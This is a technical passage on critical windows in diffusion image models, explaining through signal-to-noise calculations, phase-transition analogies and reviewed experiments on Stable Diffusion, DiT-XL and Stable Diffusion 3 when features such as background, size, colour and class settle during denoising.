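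Each window spans the rise of a from 0.5 to 2, so two windows stay separate only if the distances that determine them differ by a factor of about four. In Stable Diffusion, the SNR rises about 600-fold over the first 80% of the timesteps. Each window needs at least a 16-fold rise, so only two complete windows fit in that period without overlapping. If real features behave like these clusters, most of their windows must overlap, and we should expect only a rough order with many exceptions.

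Li, Karan and Chen argue that a diffusion model can't fit in many levels of choice, because Gaussian noise shrinks all distances at once. A language model, by contrast, can make a new choice at every word. The paper also shows that the order of choices depends on how the noising process destroys information. One can make a model settle the parts of a message in any order by choosing the order in which they are hidden.

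### Features without separate clusters

Many features have no natural clusters. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should need less noising to turn red or yellow than to turn purple. Their theorems require clearly separated groups, so they don't cover colour, height or orientation when these vary continuously.

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, argue that features with high variance across images, such as layout, emerge first, and that disturbing the image early changes the result more than disturbing it late.

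A single Gaussian cloud is enough to show why. Let λ be the variance of clean images in some direction, for example from dark to bright. The signal in that direction is as strong as the noise when the overall SNR is 1/λ. The same holds for spatial frequencies, but here the direction can be any pattern, not only a wave. This SNR is 0.0025 for λ = 400 and 0.125 for λ = 8, the same two values as for the clusters. With a single cloud, the feature becomes clearer without splitting into alternatives.

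The same model shows why early disturbances matter more. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, a small push in this direction changes the final image by the size of the push multiplied by

√(λ / (ᾱ · λ + 1 − ᾱ))

With λ = 400, a push at the very start grows by a factor of 20, while a push at an SNR of 1 grows by a factor of only 1.4. In a direction with λ = 0.01, such as fine grain, an early push shrinks to a tenth of its size. An early push therefore mainly changes the picture's broad features.

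### The same transition in physics

Physicists have studied these windows as phase transitions, like the point at which a cooling metal becomes magnetic. The metal has no preferred direction until it cools below a critical temperature. Its atoms then line up one way or the other, and a tiny initial bias can determine which.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) look for the moment when the neutral state becomes unstable. In the two-cluster example, let y be the position of x_t along the line between the centres, with y = 0 halfway between cat and dog. For a sampler that adds fresh noise, the average motion as t decreases is

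dy = (−y + 2a · tanh(a · y)) · |dt|

Near the midpoint, tanh(a · y) is about a · y, so the motion is (2a² − 1) · y. This pulls the image back to the midpoint until a reaches 0.71, when the single valley splits into two and the motion starts pushing the image away. With ‖μ‖ = 20, the split happens at t = 3.3, slightly before the centre of the window. Raya and Ambrogioni worked out the full transition for data with only two possible points. Li and Chen's theorems cover far more kinds of data but don't describe this change in stability.

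Biroli and colleagues (2024) studied two round Gaussian clusters and used "speciation" for the moment when a sample's cluster is decided. Their formula for this time, t = ½ ln d, agrees with ln‖μ‖ when ‖μ‖² grows in proportion to d, the number of dimensions. For real data, they suggested a shortcut: find the noise level that hides the direction of greatest variance. According to Li and Chen, this gave precise predictions for a simple image model trained on two classes.

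Sclocchi and colleagues (2024) replaced the clusters with a kind of grammar, in which high-level symbols produce lower-level ones over several stages. They also noised and restored real photographs, then compared each result with its original using the layers of an image classifier. Early layers respond to simple patterns, and later ones to what the picture shows. Li and Chen report that similarity changed sharply within a narrow range of noise. This experiment doesn't depend on labels such as "style" or "object", but it can't identify which recognisable feature has changed.

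These results do not yet give a full theory of how images form. In *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, Ambrogioni (2026) found that patterns covering large parts of the image lose stability at the critical points, and the denoiser then amplifies them. Ambrogioni also says that a precise link between critical windows and the physical theory of phase transitions is still missing.

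### Tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1

Li and Chen tested their account on generated images. They made 250 pictures of cars with 500 sampling steps, added 350 to 490 steps of noise to each, and restored it. They then used CLIP to classify the originals and the restored pictures by background (city, road or field), size of the car and strength of colour. They repeated this with 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, using 100 steps and classifying by apparent gender. The table gives the range in which agreement with the original fell most clearly. The last two columns assume evenly spaced timesteps on Stable Diffusion's schedule.

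| Feature | Change in agreement | Timesteps | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the car | Falls by 25% | 960 to 980 | 0.0075 to 0.0060 |
| Size of the car | Falls by 15% | 940 to 980 | 0.0094 to 0.0060 |
| Colour of the car | Falls less sharply | 900 to 940 | 0.014 to 0.0094 |
| Apparent gender | Falls from over 80% to about 50% | 800 to 840 | 0.039 to 0.027 |

Li and Chen conclude that the model chooses size and background before colour. This order fits the theory, but the difference in timing is small. All three car features change within the noisiest tenth of the timesteps, and the SNRs for background and colour differ by less than a factor of two. Under the two-cluster rule, these SNRs would correspond to ‖μ‖ values of about 12 and 9, whose windows would overlap almost completely.

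The result for gender is clearer because, with two labels, 50% agreement is roughly what chance would produce. By timestep 840, the noise had apparently erased the original gender, and since the prompt didn't specify one, the model could produce either gender when it denoised the image again.

Li and Chen acknowledge that both experiments are preliminary. Each used one prompt, and the researchers chose the features by looking at the images. The car prompt also asked for a bright car in an empty street. If the model still had this prompt while restoring the pictures, the prompt could have preserved features that the noise had already hidden.

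### Tests on transformers

In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on DiT-XL, which takes class labels as input, and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They measure time from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise.

In the first experiment, images were noised and then restored without a label or prompt. The share that came back as a different class jumped at about 0.5 in DiT-XL and very close to 1 in Stable Diffusion 3. The average error per pixel rose smoothly in both models, so pixel error alone would not have revealed the change of class.

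They then gave DiT-XL the label "golden retriever" for only part of a run. Using the label between 0.7 and 0.2 was enough to produce a recognisable dog, while using it only outside that range gave a much worse result. When they shortened the period to a tenth of the run, the label worked best between about 0.5 and 0.4. This agrees with the restoration test, although none of these short periods gave the label enough time to work well. In Stable Diffusion 3, the corresponding tests suggested that the window was at the noisy end of the run.

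Another experiment tested when the network needs attention across the whole image. It limited each image token's attention to nearby tokens but left the label or text available everywhere. With this restriction throughout the run, DiT-XL produced several small dogs merged into one another. Restoring full attention around 0.4 helped most, close to the time when the label mattered most. This makes sense if forming a dog requires coordinating its head, body and legs across the image, while a patch of fur can be completed later from the fur around it.

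One result doesn't fit the simple theory. In DiT-XL, the label changed the denoiser's output most at about 0.2, long after the class had settled. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret this as wasted computation. Alternatively, the label may still have been improving details such as fur texture, which can change the output without changing the class. A large effect on the denoiser's output at some noise level is therefore weak evidence that the model is making its main choice there.

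The two thresholds aren't good evidence for their suggestion that stronger models settle the class at higher noise, because the models use different schedules and image sizes. If DiT-XL follows the schedule of Ho and colleagues, its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an SNR of 0.085. Stable Diffusion 3 had four times as many latent positions in these tests, so the same visible clarity would occur at an SNR of about 0.021, which is a noise weight of 0.87 in a rectified-flow model. If their time scale for Stable Diffusion 3 is the noise weight, the schedule and image size account for most of the gap between 0.5 and 1.

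### Size of the difference, not the type of feature

Nothing in the mathematics refers to style, objects or detail. It predicts an order from the distance between the alternatives, and that distance depends on both the strength of a difference and how much of the image it covers. If n numbers each differ from the midpoint by c, then

‖μ‖ = c · √n

Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 numbers. A faint tint that shifts every number by 0.15 has norm ‖μ‖ ≈ 19, while an accessory that shifts 100 numbers by 0.3 has ‖μ‖ = 3. The tint shifts each number half as much, but the model should determine it at an SNR roughly 41 times lower.

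This fits several of the measured timings. In tests by Sammani and colleagues, time of day and weather, which cover the whole picture, have early deadlines, while accessories have late ones. The account also explains why two styles can behave differently. Picasso's distorted shapes change large areas in a coordinated way, while Monet's brushwork varies from place to place and its exact pattern differs between paintings.

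The colour of a single table is harder to explain, because Sammani and colleagues found an early deadline for it even though a table may cover little of the image. Calling the difference "large" only after seeing the result would let the theory explain any outcome. To test the theory fairly, researchers could generate pairs of images that differ in one feature, calculate the distance between their latents, and predict the order in which the features should settle before running the timing experiment. Biroli and colleagues' two-class prediction comes close to this, but none of the tests on text-to-image models described here used this procedure.

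### What changes when there is a prompt

In the two-cluster model, denoising can produce either a cat or a dog because nothing specifies which. A prompt with the word "cat" removes that choice, so the theory applies most directly to features that the prompt leaves open, like the technician's gender.

Prompt switching raises a different question, which the same model can answer. Suppose a run has been heading for a dog and is at the centre of the dog cluster when the prompt changes to "cat". Assume no guidance and a sampler that adds no fresh noise. The final image then lies on the cat's side of the midpoint if the switch happens at an SNR below

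1 / (3λ)

where λ is now the variance among images *of cats* in the direction that separates cats from dogs. With λ = 1, the deadline is an SNR of one third, for ‖μ‖ = 20 and ‖μ‖ = 3 alike. The distance between the clusters drops out, because the new prompt pulls harder when the target is further away. With λ = 100, the deadline comes much earlier, at 0.0033. A denoiser that knows cats can vary a great deal in some direction will accept an unusual value there instead of correcting it.

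This gives a different reason for the early deadlines of global features. Pictures that fit the same prompt vary widely in overall brightness and palette, so the denoiser keeps whatever brightness and palette the noisy image already has. A restoration test and a prompt-switching test can therefore also give different results even in a perfect model, since the first depends on the distance between alternatives and the second on the variation within the new alternative. A base prompt changes both quantities, which may partly explain how context affects insertion.

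Guidance moves the deadline again. For a run prompted with "cat", guidance of strength w adds this push to the denoiser's direction:

w · (1 − tanh(m·x_t)) · m

The push is strongest while the image still looks like a dog and disappears once the image looks like a cat. With λ = 1, a large ‖μ‖ and w = 6.5, the deadline moves from an SNR of one third to about 6.8. The push is also weak at very high noise, where m is short. This agrees with Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Entropic Signature*, who found that guidance helps most within a limited range of noise levels.

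Stable Diffusion also departs from the theory because its training never quite reaches pure noise, where the theorems start. For a difference with ‖μ‖ = 20, a is already 1.4 at the noisiest timestep. The network has learned that a lean towards one side in such a noisy image usually reflects the original image, and it probably treats a chance lean the same way when generation starts from pure noise. Large differences would then begin to settle at the first step. This may be one reason why Tinaz and colleagues could read a rough layout from the activations so early.
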